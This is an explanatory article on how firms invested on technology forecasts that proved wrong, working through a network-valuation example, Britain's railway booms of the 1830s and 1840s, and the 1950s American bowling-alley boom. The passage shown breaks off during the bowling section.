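# How investors and firms acted on confident technology forecasts that turned out wrong

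## How a forecast becomes an investment

Railways, power stations, telephone networks and data centres cost a great deal to build and serve customers for years or decades. Companies decide to build them based on forecasts of what a technology will do, how many people will pay for it, and when. Some of these forecasts have been badly wrong. Investors put money into British railways in the 1840s, American bowling alleys in the 1950s, nuclear plants around 1970, fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s and driverless trucks in the 2010s, and in each case demand was far lower or came far later than they expected. In 2026 technology companies are building data centres for artificial intelligence based on similar forecasts, and investors disagree about whether they will prove right.

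### From a claim to a contract

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, explained on its fourth-quarter 2025 earnings call (January 2026) how its technology forecast led to its investment plans. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said that consumers, companies and governments were adopting AI models, which needed more and more computation. He said that TSMC's customers had given it a positive outlook, and that the cloud providers who buy from those customers had asked TSMC directly for manufacturing capacity. TSMC raised its forecast for AI-chip revenue growth to a mid-to-high 50s percentage per year from 2024 to 2029. At 55% a year, revenue rises about ninefold in five years. The finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that TSMC planned capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as factories, of $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, up from $40.9 billion the year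 before.

When a cloud provider requests chips, it is forecasting what its own customers will want. Every company in the supply chain ultimately relies on a guess about demand from final users, and TSMC builds factories based on that guess.

*The Coherence Side of Rationality* (Giustinelli and Rossi, 2025) used a Duke University survey of firms' internal plans and found that over 80% of chief financial officers' forecasts stay close to simple rules from business-school textbooks. Roughly 90% of large firms then compare the return they expect with a required return, according to *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025). The required return is on average three percentage points above the firms' cost of capital, which helps against small errors. But it doesn't show whether the forecast growth rate is wrong, because the formula works the same way with 50% as with 20%.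 *Corporate Finance and Reality* (Graham, 2022), which surveyed finance chiefs, concluded that companies often calculate a project's net present value (its future earnings in today's money, less its cost) to justify a choice they reached some other way.

### Building before the customers come

A company usually has to order an asset before demand for it appears, because of the lead time between ordering the asset and first using it. Koeva Brooks (2000), in *The Facts About Time*, collected construction times from newspapers and trade journals and found that a new plant takes about two years in most industries, in both booms and slumps. New grid lines take 5 to 15 years to plan and complete, compared with one to three years for a data centre, according to *Electricity 2026* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA). An earlier IEA survey found that buyers were waiting up to four years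 for a large transformer.

The finance chiefs in Graham's study consider their own plans reliable for only two years ahead. A plant ordered today takes about two years to open, so it starts earning only at about the time its owner stops trusting the plan.

Amazon pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill a customer, according to its summary of chief executive Andy Jassy's 2026 letter to shareholders. The buildings then last 30 years or more and the chips five or six. During a fast expansion, paying this early reduces free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital expenditure, even if the expansion will eventually be profitable. Weak cash flow in the early years is therefore poor evidence of whether the investment will succeed.

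A company can still change its mind before construction starts. *On Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags*, a working paper on commercial buildings, finds that planning takes about a year and a half, during which developers abandon roughly a third of projects. Once construction had started, only 9% of the firms in Koeva Brooks's sample delayed or dropped a plant. The two samples cover different kinds of building, but the gap is wide. Selling the assets usually recovers only part of the money. *Asset Specificity of Non-Financial Firms* puts the average liquidation value of American companies' property, plant and equipment at 35% of cost after depreciation, the accounting practice of spreading an asset's cost over the years it should last. A company can benefit from waiting for better information, but a rival may win the customers in the meantime.

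Once the asset exists, its profit depends heavily on utilisation, the share of capacity in use. Depreciation is as large on an idle factory as on a busy one, so margins rise and fall with utilisation. TSMC named higher utilisation as one of the two main reasons its gross margin rose 3.8 percentage points in 2025, to 59.9%.

### One network, several futures

Suppose a company builds a network for $1 billion. The network lasts ten years and, after running costs, earns $50 million in its first year. Investors require a return of 10% a year, so $110 a year from now is worth $100 today, and a dollar earned in year ten is worth 39 cents. If earnings grow at a rate g each year, their total value today, in millions of dollars, is the sum of 50 × (1 + g)^(t − 1) ÷ 1.1^t over years t = 1 to 10. Investors earn their required return if that sum is at least 1,000.

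| What happens | Value today of the earnings | Result against the $1 billion cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings grow 50% a year | $2.65 billion | gain of $1.65 billion |
| Earnings grow 28% a year | about $1 billion | roughly breaks even |
| Earnings grow 20% a year | $0.69 billion | loss of $0.31 billion |
| 50% growth, starting one year late | $1.74 billion | gain of $0.74 billion |
| 50% growth, starting two years late | $1.13 billion | gain of $0.13 billion |
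| 50% growth, starting three years late | $0.73 billion | loss of $0.27 billion |

The project loses nearly a third of the investment if growth is 20% a year, even though that would be fast for most businesses. The network still takes in $1.3 billion over its life, but the money comes too late to give investors their 10% return.

The bottom row shows a forecast that was right about everything except the date. The network keeps ageing before customers arrive, so a three-year delay cuts off the last three years of the growth path, which account for 63% of its value.

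Early results are a weak guide to which growth path the company is on. The 50% and 20% paths both bring in $50 million in year one, then $75 million and $60 million in year two. Depreciation is $100 million a year if the company spreads the cost evenly, so the accounts show a loss in both years on both paths. Utilisation is also low at first, even on the 50% path. If the company sized the network to be just full in year ten of that path, and earnings rise in step with traffic, the network runs at under 3% of capacity in its first year.

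If the owner learns after a year that growth will be 20%, the remaining nine years of earnings are worth $0.71 billion at that point, while liquidation at the average rate would bring in about $0.32 billion. A sensible owner keeps the network running, and so would every other owner in the same position. Surplus capacity can therefore stay on the market and hold prices down long after everyone has recognised the mistake.

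### Five ways to be wrong

A forecast can be wrong about the technology, the amount of demand, the date, the price, or who earns the profit. The field of technology forecasting covers only some of these. The definition in the National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* includes invention, timing, performance and rate of diffusion, but not what people will pay.

The technology may never work, or may work less well than its makers promised. How accurate forecasters have been about this depends a good deal on what counts as success. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and the predictions proved quite accurate. They counted a prediction as true if somebody had demonstrated a working system, offered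 one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally. They chose that test because armies often buy new weapons only when a war makes them necessary. An investor could therefore have backed a technology that passed the test but had no customers.

In the 20% row of the table, the demand forecast was too high. The network works and customers like it, but there are too few of them.

The best-known evidence on how well forecasts predict dates is *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). According to Kott and Perconti's summary, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and 14% of longer ones. A forecast passed if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. A ten-year forecast could therefore pass with an error of three years, and a three-year delay is enough to make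 the network fail. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. Predicted dates were too early about as often as they were too late. But for a firm that has already built, late demand is much worse than early demand, because the network ages before it fills.

An investment can lose money because prices fall, even when the forecast of volume was exactly right. If traffic on the network grows 50% a year, as hoped, but the price of carrying each unit falls 20% a year and running costs fall with it, earnings grow 20% a year (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2) and the network loses money. A price fall of about 15% a year is enough to wipe out the whole gain.

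Greenwood and Hanson (2013), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, studied the market for dry bulk carriers, cargo ships that take 18 to 36 months to build. Daily lease rates for a five-year-old ship of a common size rose from $5,325 in 2001 to $61,000 in December 2007. Owners responded by ordering more ships, and by August 2008 the orders exceeded 75% of the fleet already at sea. By 2011 lease rates and second-hand prices were nearly back where they had started. Greenwood and Hanson fitted a model to 35 years of data and estimated that owners made two errors. Owners expected about half of a boom in demand to remain after three years, when less than a third did, and they anticipated only about half of their rivals' response. The model matched the data only when it included both errors. Investors may instead have knowingly accepted low returns in good times. Greenwood and Hanson could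 not entirely rule this out, but they judged the swings in returns too large for it to explain.

Last, the forecast may be entirely correct while the profit goes to someone other than the investor. If three companies each build the $1 billion network and split the 50% growth path evenly, each one's share is worth $0.88 billion. All three lose money, while customers get three networks to choose from. Suppliers can also take the profit. Amazon, for example, is competing with its chip suppliers over who keeps the earnings from the same demand for AI computing. It expects that designing its own AI chips will save it tens of billions of dollars a year in capital expenditure and add several percentage points to its operating margin, compared with renting out computers built on other companies' chips.

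### A wrong forecast and a bad bet

If the network's builders had given 50% growth only a one-in-six chance and expected 20% growth otherwise, the network would have been worth $1.02 billion on average. That is slightly more than it costs, so building it would have been reasonable, even though it would lose money five times out of six. A loss caused by a wrong forecast therefore doesn't show that the investment was a bad bet. A bad bet is one that the odds did not justify on the evidence available when the investor made it, even if it makes money. If the chance of 50% growth were one in twenty, the network would be worth $0.79 billion on average, and building it would be a mistake even if that growth then arrived.

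In *Shakeouts and Market Crashes*, Barbarino and Jovanovic (2004) model a new market whose size nobody knows. Firms add capacity step by step and find the limit only by building past it, at which point the price collapses. Most new markets are small and a few are enormous, so each successful expansion is evidence that the market is one of the enormous ones. With the spread of market sizes they used for telecommunications, adding 100 units of capacity carries about a one-in-three risk of overshooting if the industry has already sold 100 units, but only about 5% if it has sold 1,000. Firms therefore rationally grow more optimistic until the crash. Barbarino and Jovanovic also concluded that American telecom capacity had grown too slowly before the crash of 2000, given what people knew, because the whole industry learns something about the size of the market from each expansion, and the firm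 paying for it ignores that benefit to the others.

The model assumes that every investor is rational, and Barbarino and Jovanovic picked its parameters to fit the telecom boom, so it can't show whether the actual investors were rational. It does show that a crash alone doesn't prove that investors were foolish. Evidence of that has to come from what they knew and ignored at the time, or from the odds they gave themselves. Graham's surveys provide evidence about the odds. Finance chiefs' forecasts seem to be about right on average, but their ranges are too narrow, so results land outside them far more often than they expect. A builder who is sure of 50% growth and never considers a three-year delay has made that error, regardless of the outcome.

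The famous failures are also a selected sample. People remember the railways and the fibre networks because they ended badly, so these cases can't show how often confident investment fails. *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015) examines world equity markets from the start of the twentieth century and finds that a market that had doubled later gave back the gain only about 10% of the time. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) calls bubbles, which it defines as large booms that a crash then reverses, "extremely rare". Neither finding applies directly to physical networks, because a share index can hold its value while the company that laid the cable goes bankrupt. Nobody has assembled a comparable count of infrastructure forecasts.

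The opposite mistake, passing up an investment that would have paid off, leaves even less of a record. Gormsen and Huber calculate that American firms kept their required returns high while the cost of capital fell, and that by 2019 their investment had fallen short of a standard model's prediction by an amount equal to 20% of the country's capital stock. Some of the missing investment would presumably have gone into profitable networks and plants.

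## British railways, 1830 to 1850

Britain had two railway booms in twenty years. Critics called both of them reckless, and investors in the first one made money.

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, a 30-mile line that opened in September 1830, earned so much from passengers that promoters soon proposed lines nearly four times as long. The country had 338 miles of railway in service at the end of 1835. Parliament authorised about 1,700 more miles between 1835 and 1837, while the first long lines were still under construction.

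The railway boom of the 1830s was wildly speculative but still profitable for investors, as the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) showed in *This time is different*. He reconstructed it and the boom of the 1840s from newspapers and parliamentary papers of the time. Sceptics had good arguments. The editors of the London weekly *John Bull* pointed out that Liverpool and Manchester had unusually close commercial ties and that many passengers on the railway between them had come out of curiosity. The economist John Stuart Mill thought it absurd to expect profits from both the Great Western and the London and Southampton. Share prices fell after the crash of 1837, and the lines cost about twice what their engineers had estimated. But by 1845 railways paid average dividends of 5% or 6%, when government bonds paid about 3%. In the 1830s British investors also lost heavily on loans to American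 states and on new banks at home, so by 1844 railways looked like the one new investment that had worked.

Investors in the 1840s also wrongly believed that traffic on the early lines had far exceeded the forecasts. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, checked this belief against figures that the historian M. C. Reed had collected for six large railways. By 1843 the six had cost £11.6 million to build, compared with an 1836 estimate of £5.7 million. They earned 80% of the forecast revenue and returned 4.5% on their capital, when promoters had promised 10.3%. Traffic kept growing, and by 1845 revenue on the lines of the 1830s was within 5% or 10% of forecast, which was remarkably accurate for a new technology.

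Railway directors quoted passenger numbers, which had exceeded forecasts. In the first half of 1843 the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway carried 50% more passengers than its promoters had forecast, but they paid 35% less per mile and travelled 20% less far than forecast. Passenger revenue was therefore 78% of the forecast (1.5 × 0.65 × 0.8).

### How promoters counted traffic

To estimate the traffic on a proposed line, promoters hired specialists called traffic takers. They posted observers beside nearby roads day and night for two weeks to count stagecoaches. They assumed that a four-horse coach carried ten passengers and a two-horse coach eight. They doubled the total because they expected a railway to attract new travellers, and valued each journey at two pence a mile (a pound had 240 pence). They also counted freight already moving on the roads, but did not double it. They usually estimated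 running costs at a third of revenue. The Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway's engineer justified that share mainly by noting that it was the most common figure in other companies' applications.

The assumption that a railway would double passenger traffic came from a single line. Coaches between Liverpool and Manchester had carried about 450 passengers a day, and within two years the railway was carrying up to 1,200. In 1832 the promoters of the London and Birmingham Railway told Parliament that they were assuming only a twofold increase. Parliament passed their bill, and later promoters cited it as a precedent.

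The traffic takers' forecasting method had several errors that happened to cancel out. Railways attracted more passengers than the traffic takers assumed, on shorter trips and at lower fares. The traffic takers also assumed that traffic would jump once and then stay level, so they missed the growth that brought revenue up to their forecasts around 1845. Investors then had no reason to expect the errors to cancel again on lines built in a different place and decade.

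Official railway profit estimates assumed twice the existing coach traffic, which was widely considered too cautious. Dionysius Lardner, a popular science writer, advised railway investors in December 1835 to assume the same doubling. He raised this to three times in June 1836 and to four times that August, in a lecture to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Other participants objected that he had too little data, but promoters quoted the fourfold figure for years. If traffic did quadruple, the official profit estimate was a safe minimum.

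### Parliament and the rush of 1845

A railway company needed an Act of Parliament to force landowners to sell. Committees of both Houses heard evidence for and against each line, and rival companies usually paid for the opposition. From the 1830s the committees also had to report whether the line would earn more than its running costs. MPs mainly wanted to stop companies from digging up estates and then abandoning the work, but investors took their approval as an endorsement.

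Parliament authorised 805 miles of railway in 1844 and 2,700 in 1845. Traffic takers hired by promoters forecast a profit of 7% on capital for the 1845 lines, while many investors hoped for the 10% that a few of the best older lines paid. Promoters rushed to submit plans for the next session before the deadline of 30 November 1845, and the committees could not cope with the number of bills. A Commons committee reported that inquiries into traffic and profit took up too much time "with little public benefit", and the House stopped requiring them. Some committees still heard traffic evidence in 1846, when Parliament authorised a record 4,538 miles. In 1847 promoters no longer hired traffic takers.

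J. Scott, a lawyer who wrote a guide for promoters in the spring of 1846, welcomed the change. He argued that capitalists' willingness to pay for new lines already proved that the country needed them. But many of those capitalists were counting on Parliament to reject the bad lines. They also judged a line by the notables who sponsored it as members of its provisional committee, and some notables sold the use of their names. One Fellow of the Royal Society advertised in *The Times* that he would join any provisional committee in return for shares at a guaranteed profit.

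Investors typically paid only about a twentieth of a share's price up front and owed the rest in instalments, which the company called in as it built the line. Railway spending therefore peaked in 1847, two years after share prices did. It reached £44 million that year, when the national government's whole budget was about £50 million.

### What the new lines cost and earned

Promoters told investors in the 1840s that a new line would cost about £20,000 a mile to build and bring in about £2,000 a mile each year. Actual costs were mostly 50% to 100% higher, and the new lines brought in about £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year (Odlyzko 2012, *The Railway Mania*). If running costs took 40% of revenue, the promoters' figures imply an annual return of 6%. A line that cost £30,000 a mile and brought in £1,500 would have returned 3%, and one that cost £40,000 and brought in £1,000 would have returned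 1.5%. The best-known index of railway share prices peaked at 167.9 in the summer of 1845. By the close of 1849 it had lost 64% and stood at 60.5.

Across old and new lines together, annual revenue per mile fell from £3,470 in 1845 to £2,080 in 1850. The true fall may have been smaller, because in his earlier paper Odlyzko puts the industry's 1845 revenue at about £6 million on some 2,500 miles, or only £2,400 a mile. The new lines did badly on either set of figures. The public was taking to railways quickly, and total revenue more than doubled in those five years to about £13 million, but the companies laid track faster than traffic grew.

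The two errors combined in the East Anglian Railway, formed in 1847 by the merger of three small companies. The same promoters had taken all three lines through Parliament in 1845. They expected to build cheaply because the land was flat and inexpensive.

| | Plan, 1845 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 87 miles | 68 miles |
| Construction cost | £764,400 | £1,247,382 |
| Cost per mile | £8,786 | £18,342 |
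| Annual revenue | £93,074 | £46,694 (in 1855) |
| Revenue per mile | £1,070 | £687 |
| Annual profit | £58,506 | about £29,400 at the planned margin |
| Return on cost | 7.7% | about 2.4% |

The plan assumed that 63% of revenue would be profit. Applying the same margin to revenue in 1855, when most of the network had been open for years, gives the 2.4% return. The return would have been 3.7% if the promoters had been wrong only about cost, and 4.9% if they had been wrong only about revenue per mile. The cost overrun therefore reduced the return more, although either error alone would have made the investment a poor one. In 1855 the company still paid no dividend on its ordinary shares, and it could not pay the full promised dividend on some of its preference shares, which are entitled to a fixed dividend first.

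### What the published figures showed

An investor in 1846 could have tested the forecasts with published figures. The government taxed stagecoaches by the number of seats they were licensed to carry, so it had good records of coach capacity. George Porter, a statistician at the Board of Trade, had used them in a well-known book to estimate coach travel in 1834 at 358 million passenger-miles a year. Under the traffic takers' own method, doubling this figure and assuming a fare of two pence a mile gives £6 million a year, the most that railways could expect to earn from passengers if they replaced practically every coach in the country. Railways in 1845 earned £56 from freight for every £100 from passengers, which adds about £3 million. Odlyzko calculates that the method could therefore support total revenue of about £9 million a year.

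The traffic takers' forecasts for the lines Parliament authorised from 1844 to 1846, plus the revenue of the older lines, came to at least £24 million. Investors hoping for a 10% return on all the capital they expected the industry to spend needed between £30 million and £60 million in revenue. Odlyzko thinks double counting explains much of the gap. A coach passenger crossing a county might pass close to three or four proposed railways, and the promoters of each would count the fare as their own.

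The £9 million limit was too low. Railways took in £14.4 million in 1851 because freight and the economy kept growing, which the method did not allow for. An investor who relied on the calculation would have known that the forecasts could not all come true, but not how much the railways would earn. Odlyzko also made the calculation with hindsight, and he found nobody in the 1840s who had done it in full.

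Lardner came closest. By October 1846 he was a much better guide than he had been ten years before, and in a survey for the *Edinburgh Review* he calculated what 9,000 miles of railway would have to earn. The existing lines needed about £3,000 a mile to pay an average profit of 5%. At that rate the public would have to spend £27 million a year on railways, and passenger numbers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. He spent about 200 words of an article of about 25,000 on this calculation, then said that he lacked the space to continue.

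Lardner's survey also contained evidence against the "direct" lines, which promoters laid out as straight as possible between two cities, skipping the towns in between. The average railway trip was only about 15 miles, and he wrote that traffic between the end points did little for a line's finances. Other periodicals reprinted the passage, but investors went on backing direct lines. Companies built only a few of them, and those failed financially.

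Investors had several reasons to ignore the warnings, some of them sensible. Lardner had publicly argued that steamships could not cross the Atlantic, shortly before one did in 1838, and had then left for America after a personal scandal. John Ramsay McCulloch, the best-known British economist of the 1840s, warned in 1846 that many of the new lines would ruin their promoters, but he had been saying much the same since 1832. The lines of the 1830s had done far better than he expected, so an investor in 1845 who remembered the sceptics of 1835 had a fair reason to discount them. Neither McCulloch nor the railway columnist of the *Era*, a small weekly for pub-keepers that warned investors earlier than most, offered any calculation.

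Among the most prominent critics, the editors of *The Times* and *The Economist* asked whether the country could raise the money for construction, but said little about what the lines would earn. James Morrison, a very rich merchant and MP, complained that railway profits would be too high and campaigned for lower fares. Odlyzko thinks such warnings may even have encouraged people to buy shares. Morrison predicted in 1846 that the industry's capital might reach £560 million in 20 or 30 years, earning £28 million a year. The industry reached that capital in 1872 and that profit in 1875. Investors in 1846 were counting on profits of that size by about 1850.

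Charles Mackay was confident in the railways even though he had written about earlier bubbles in *Extraordinary Popular Delusions* (1841). In October 1845, as editor of a Glasgow newspaper, he told its readers that the South Sea scheme of 1720 had been a delusion but that railways had a "broad and secure" foundation. Odlyzko (2012) found in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* that Mackay never gave figures to support his confidence in railway profits. Mackay also did not mention his own part in the boom when he revised *Extraordinary Popular Delusions* in 1852.

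### Fraud and forecasts

After the crash many people blamed dishonest directors, above all George Hudson, the "Railway King", who ran several of the largest companies. Early in 1849 investigators showed that he had falsified accounts and taken shareholders' money. Arthur Smith had gone further in his 1848 pamphlet *The Bubble of the Age*, claiming that railways made no profits and paid dividends out of new investors' money.

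Smith's claim was easy to test once companies almost stopped raising capital in the early 1850s. The dividends of the major lines he had attacked fell but did not disappear. In *The Railway Mania*, Odlyzko concludes that fraud was real but did not cause the disaster, which came from higher costs and lower revenue than forecast. The accounting historians Arnold and McCartney had already checked about three dozen claims of fraudulent accounting in the literature and found none adequately supported, though Odlyzko adds that there were more genuine cases than their work might suggest. Corruption may have raised building costs, but probably not by much, because costs stayed high after the crash, when professional accountants were checking the books.

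The best evidence comes from one of Hudson's companies, the York and North Midland. A committee of shareholders spent nearly half a year on its accounts. After interest on debt, lines that Parliament had authorised before 1845 earned 7.65%, those from 1845 earned 4.15%, and those from 1846 earned 0.07%. Hudson had been chairman of all of them, so his dishonesty can't explain why the later lines earned so much less.

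Misleading accounts mattered because they hid the forecast errors while investors were still paying instalments. For example, if a company with 100 miles of track was building another 200 and had opened 150 of them, it would commonly count the revenue from all 250 open miles but pay dividends on the capital for only, say, 150, because shares in an unfinished branch did not yet qualify. If every mile cost and earned the same, this raised the apparent return by two-thirds. Such accounting was not always secret. In August 1847 Hudson asked shareholders of the Eastern Counties Railway to charge the interest on one class of shares to capital rather than to current profit.

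The forecasts were also partly dishonest. The usual cost estimate of £20,000 a mile left out expenses that every new line was bound to incur, and Odlyzko calls it a "pious fraud" that knowledgeable insiders recognised. Promoters in the 1830s had done the same, and their investors had forgiven them because the lines were profitable. It is hard to say how much of the cost overrun in the 1840s was due to deception and how much to optimism. The revenue forecasts look more like real errors, because even the traffic takers' forecasts of 7%, which investors thought too cautious, turned out too high.

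### What the country kept

Parliament authorised roughly 8,000 miles of railway from 1844 to 1846. By the end of 1850, companies had opened about 4,000 of those miles and abandoned most of the rest. Spending in 1850 was still higher than in any year before 1845. Directors had already put so much money into half-built lines that finishing them for a small return seemed better than getting nothing.

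By 1851 Britain had nearly 6,900 miles of railway, almost three times as many as in 1845, and three separate rail links between England and Scotland. The network could have cost less, since some lines duplicated others and many of the new branches lost money. But traffic kept growing through the 1850s. *The Economist* judged in 1855 that the railways were an honour to the country mechanically but "great failures" commercially.

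The losses fell mostly on ordinary shareholders. Odlyzko (2024) reports in *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* that their dividends averaged 1.83% in 1850 and 3.06% in 1858. Government bonds paid 3% to 3.5% over the same period. Parliament had limited how much railways could borrow, so railway bonds and preference shares were well protected and paid about 5% in 1850, with almost no defaults.

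Investors learned to avoid ordinary railway shares, but towns still wanted lines. In the 1860s contractors and financiers got around the borrowing limits and funded much of another 5,000 miles of railway with debt that investors could not easily see. Railway shares crashed again in 1866 and 1867.

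## The leisure society and the bowling boom, 1930 to 1975

In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that by 2030 people would work about fifteen hours a week and income per person would have grown as much as eightfold. Incomes in rich countries have grown roughly as he expected, but working hours have fallen much less than he predicted.

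By the 1960s many writers expected a "leisure society", in which people would have far more free time than work. In *The leisure revolution that never came*, Vanderkam (2014) describes how Americans saw productivity rise after the Second World War and assumed that the working week would drop to 24 hours or less. A well-known 1959 *Harvard Business Review* article argued that boredom, once a problem for aristocrats, was becoming common.

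In the same years American investors built thousands of bowling alleys, and by the mid-1960s many owners could not pay for their equipment. Most of the evidence suggests the cause was a new machine, which one of its two makers sold on easy credit, rather than the leisure forecast. Some companies did cite the forecast to justify buying lanes.

### How forecasters reached a 24-hour week

Most forecasters assumed that working hours would keep falling as they had in the first half of the twentieth century. The American factory week had fallen from roughly 60 hours in 1900 to 40 in 1950, or four hours a decade. At that rate it would reach 24 hours in 1990 and 20 in 2000, a popular date for such predictions.

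Working hours kept falling after 1945, but more slowly. According to Vanderkam, the average American worked about 1,800 hours a year in 1972 and 1,700 in 2011, and hours had fallen twice as fast between 1953 and 1972. The faster rate was about five hours a year. Even at that rate, Americans would not have reached a 24-hour week with two weeks of holiday, or 1,200 hours a year, until around 2090. A forecaster in the 1960s could have seen the slowdown in the previous decade's figures.

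In 1971 a group of British researchers forecast leisure in the United Kingdom 30 years ahead. They obtained survey data in 2001, compared it with their forecast and reconsidered their method. Investors could not wait that long to find out whether a forecast was right. Bowling proprietors who bought equipment on credit, for example, had to repay the loans within two to five years.

### Why people kept working

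A worker who earns $10 an hour for 40 hours makes $400 a week. If her wage doubles, she can earn the same $400 in 20 hours, which is a reason to work less (the income effect). But each hour off now costs her $20 instead of $10, which is a reason to work more (the substitution effect). Keynes expected the income effect to be much stronger. The Harvard economist Richard Freeman, quoted on Econlib, thinks Keynes underestimated how strongly higher pay makes even well-off people work long hours.

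Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, whom Econlib also quotes, think Keynes was misled by the English gentlemen around him. Those gentlemen lived on land and investments, so a day off cost them no wages and they felt only the income effect. Most people in the future would get rich by earning more per hour, so they would also feel the substitution effect, because each hour off would cost them more in lost wages.

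Workers also wanted to buy more. Factories were turning out cars and washing machines with fewer hours of labour for each, and many people chose to earn the money to buy them. Vanderkam adds that many households have raised their income mainly by having a second person work, so they are reluctant to accept shorter hours.

People did gain a lot of free time, but much of it came in retirement. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that in 1951 a 20-year-old man could expect to spend 33% of his remaining waking hours at work. By 2011 the figure was 20%. This fits Becker and Rayo's explanation, because retired people live on pensions and savings and, like the gentlemen, give up no wages for their leisure.

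Gilbert Burck's "There'll Be Less Leisure Than You Think", published in *Fortune* in March 1970, gave another reason to doubt the forecast. Burck argued that more people were going to work in government and in services such as health care and education, where productivity is harder to raise than in a factory. Slower productivity growth leaves less of a gain to take as free time. Americans did shift their spending in that direction, and health care grew from 4.6% of national income in 1960 to 16.4% in 2011. Burck was right about working hours, but the bowling boom had ended years before he wrote.

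### A machine to replace the pin boys

Until the 1950s most bowling alleys employed boys to stand behind the lanes and put the pins back up. The American Machine and Foundry Company (AMF) brought out a reliable automatic pinsetter in 1952. Brunswick, which had dominated the market for bowling equipment, did not get its own into production until 1956.

Automatic pinsetters saved owners little on wages but helped them in other ways. *Bowling Alleys* (1958), a report for town planners by the American Society of Planning Officials, explains that a pinsetter cost little more than the boys it replaced, but it was faster and steadier, could work all night, and let owners open in the suburbs, where pin boys were hard to hire. The first alley on the West Coast to install AMF's machines did 30% more business in its first two weeks, according to Time's *The Automatic Pin Boy*. Some of that increase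 was surely due to curiosity, since 300 people had come to watch the machines rather than the bowlers.

Owners followed their customers from the city centres to the suburbs. Sports Illustrated's *All on the Alleys* (1956) calls the move a "stampede" and cites an alley in Park Forest, Illinois, that cost $550,000 in 1954. The American Bowling Congress, which set the rules of the game, inspected lanes every year and certified those fit for league play. Its counts, which the planners' report and Time (1959) reproduce, show when the boom began.

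| Period | Certified lanes at start | Certified lanes at end | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1946 to 1951 | 40,146 | 56,004 | 6.9% |
| 1951 to 1955 | 56,004 | 60,648 | 2.0% |
| 1955 to 1957 | 60,648 | 67,967 | 5.9% |
| 1957 to 1959 | 67,967 | 87,475 | 13.4% |

The number of bowling lanes grew slowly in the first three years after AMF's machine came out. AMF was mostly putting pinsetters into existing alleys, and by 1958 it had installed more than 30,000 machines. Lane numbers began to grow quickly only after Brunswick entered the market.

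By the early 1960s the country had 130,800 lanes, 50% more than in 1959, according to Time's *Alley Cats*. The number of bowling alleys grew more slowly, from 6,600 in 1955 to about 11,000 in 1963, according to a market-research firm's figures cited by the news site Quartz. New alleys were much bigger than old ones, partly because an owner needed the same number of employees for 36 lanes as for 16.

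### Selling pinsetters on credit

Brunswick sold its machine for $7,700 in 1956, while AMF leased its own for at least $800 a year. A proprietor could start with very little money by renting a building and either leasing the equipment or paying 35% down and the rest over two to five years. This is vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to or invests in the customers who buy its equipment. Telecoms equipment makers did the same in the 1990s.

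The planners' report contains two very different estimates of what an alley earned. In their brochures, the manufacturers promised a return of more than 25% a year on the equipment. More realistic analyses estimated about 10%, and the owner's pay for running the alley had to come out of that. The manufacturers claimed that more than 20% of receipts was profit, while the accountants Ernst and Ernst had found an average of 8.2% before federal taxes. Officials of the proprietors' association thought the manufacturers were using misleading figures to attract investors.

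The difference matters a great deal to an owner with a loan to repay. At $14,000 a lane, in the middle of the range for 1958, equipment for a 16-lane alley costs $224,000. The owner pays $78,400 down and borrows $145,600. This example assumes that he repays the loan evenly over five years and calculates his profit after depreciating the equipment over ten. Depreciation is not a cash payment, so he can put the amount deducted for it toward the loan.

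| Per year | At the manufacturers' 25% | At the realistic 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit | $56,000 | $22,400 |
| Depreciation added back | $22,400 | $22,400 |
| Loan repayment | −$29,120 | −$29,120 |
| Left for interest, income tax and the owner's pay | $49,280 | $15,680 |

At 10% the owner can afford the loan, but only while business stays good. On a two-year loan he would have to repay $72,800 a year, more than the $44,800 that came in. An alley's costs also change little with the number of bowlers. If they did not change at all, a proprietor with Ernst and Ernst's 8.2% margin would lose all his profit when receipts fell by 8.2%, and a new rival nearby could easily cause a drop that large.

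The manufacturers had little reason to prevent overbuilding. They reviewed each site and tried to talk customers out of bad ones, but they would sell to anyone who could buy, even where new alleys would ruin existing ones. Each reasoned that if it refused, the other would make the sale, and the planners' report concedes that this was perhaps right. An agreement between proprietors and manufacturers to limit building would have broken the laws against restraint of trade.

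### Investors arrive

Brunswick's sales rose almost thirteenfold, from $33 million in 1954 to $422 million in 1961, according to *Brunswick Corporation*, a company history. Profits grew less than sixfold over the same period. Brunswick bought 18 companies during the boom, but bowling still made up 60% of sales in the early 1960s. Its shares rose 1,590% between 1957 and their peak in 1961, according to Quartz, which credits the figure to the *Wall Street Journal*.

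In December 1960 Brunswick filed to raise another $25.6 million with convertible debentures, a kind of bond that holders can exchange for shares. Brunswick could use the proceeds for any corporate purpose, according to a digest of filings by the SEC (1960), the American securities regulator. Lehman Brothers and Goldman Sachs were the main underwriters. Much smaller companies also tried to raise money. National Bowling Lanes operated two alleys with 40 lanes in total. In July 1961 it applied to sell 200,000 shares at $5.50 each, according to another SEC digest, which would have raised $1.1 million before fees.

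Many of the new owners came from outside the business. Sports Illustrated's *Swinging down the Lane*, from March 1960, pictures the baseball players Mickey Mantle, Stan Musial and Yogi Berra among the new proprietors at a Brunswick sales convention. In Cleveland, according to Case Western Reserve University, groups of investors invested in alleys because they could get bank loans and an alley took in cash from the day it opened. That was an advantage over a railway, which might take years to open.

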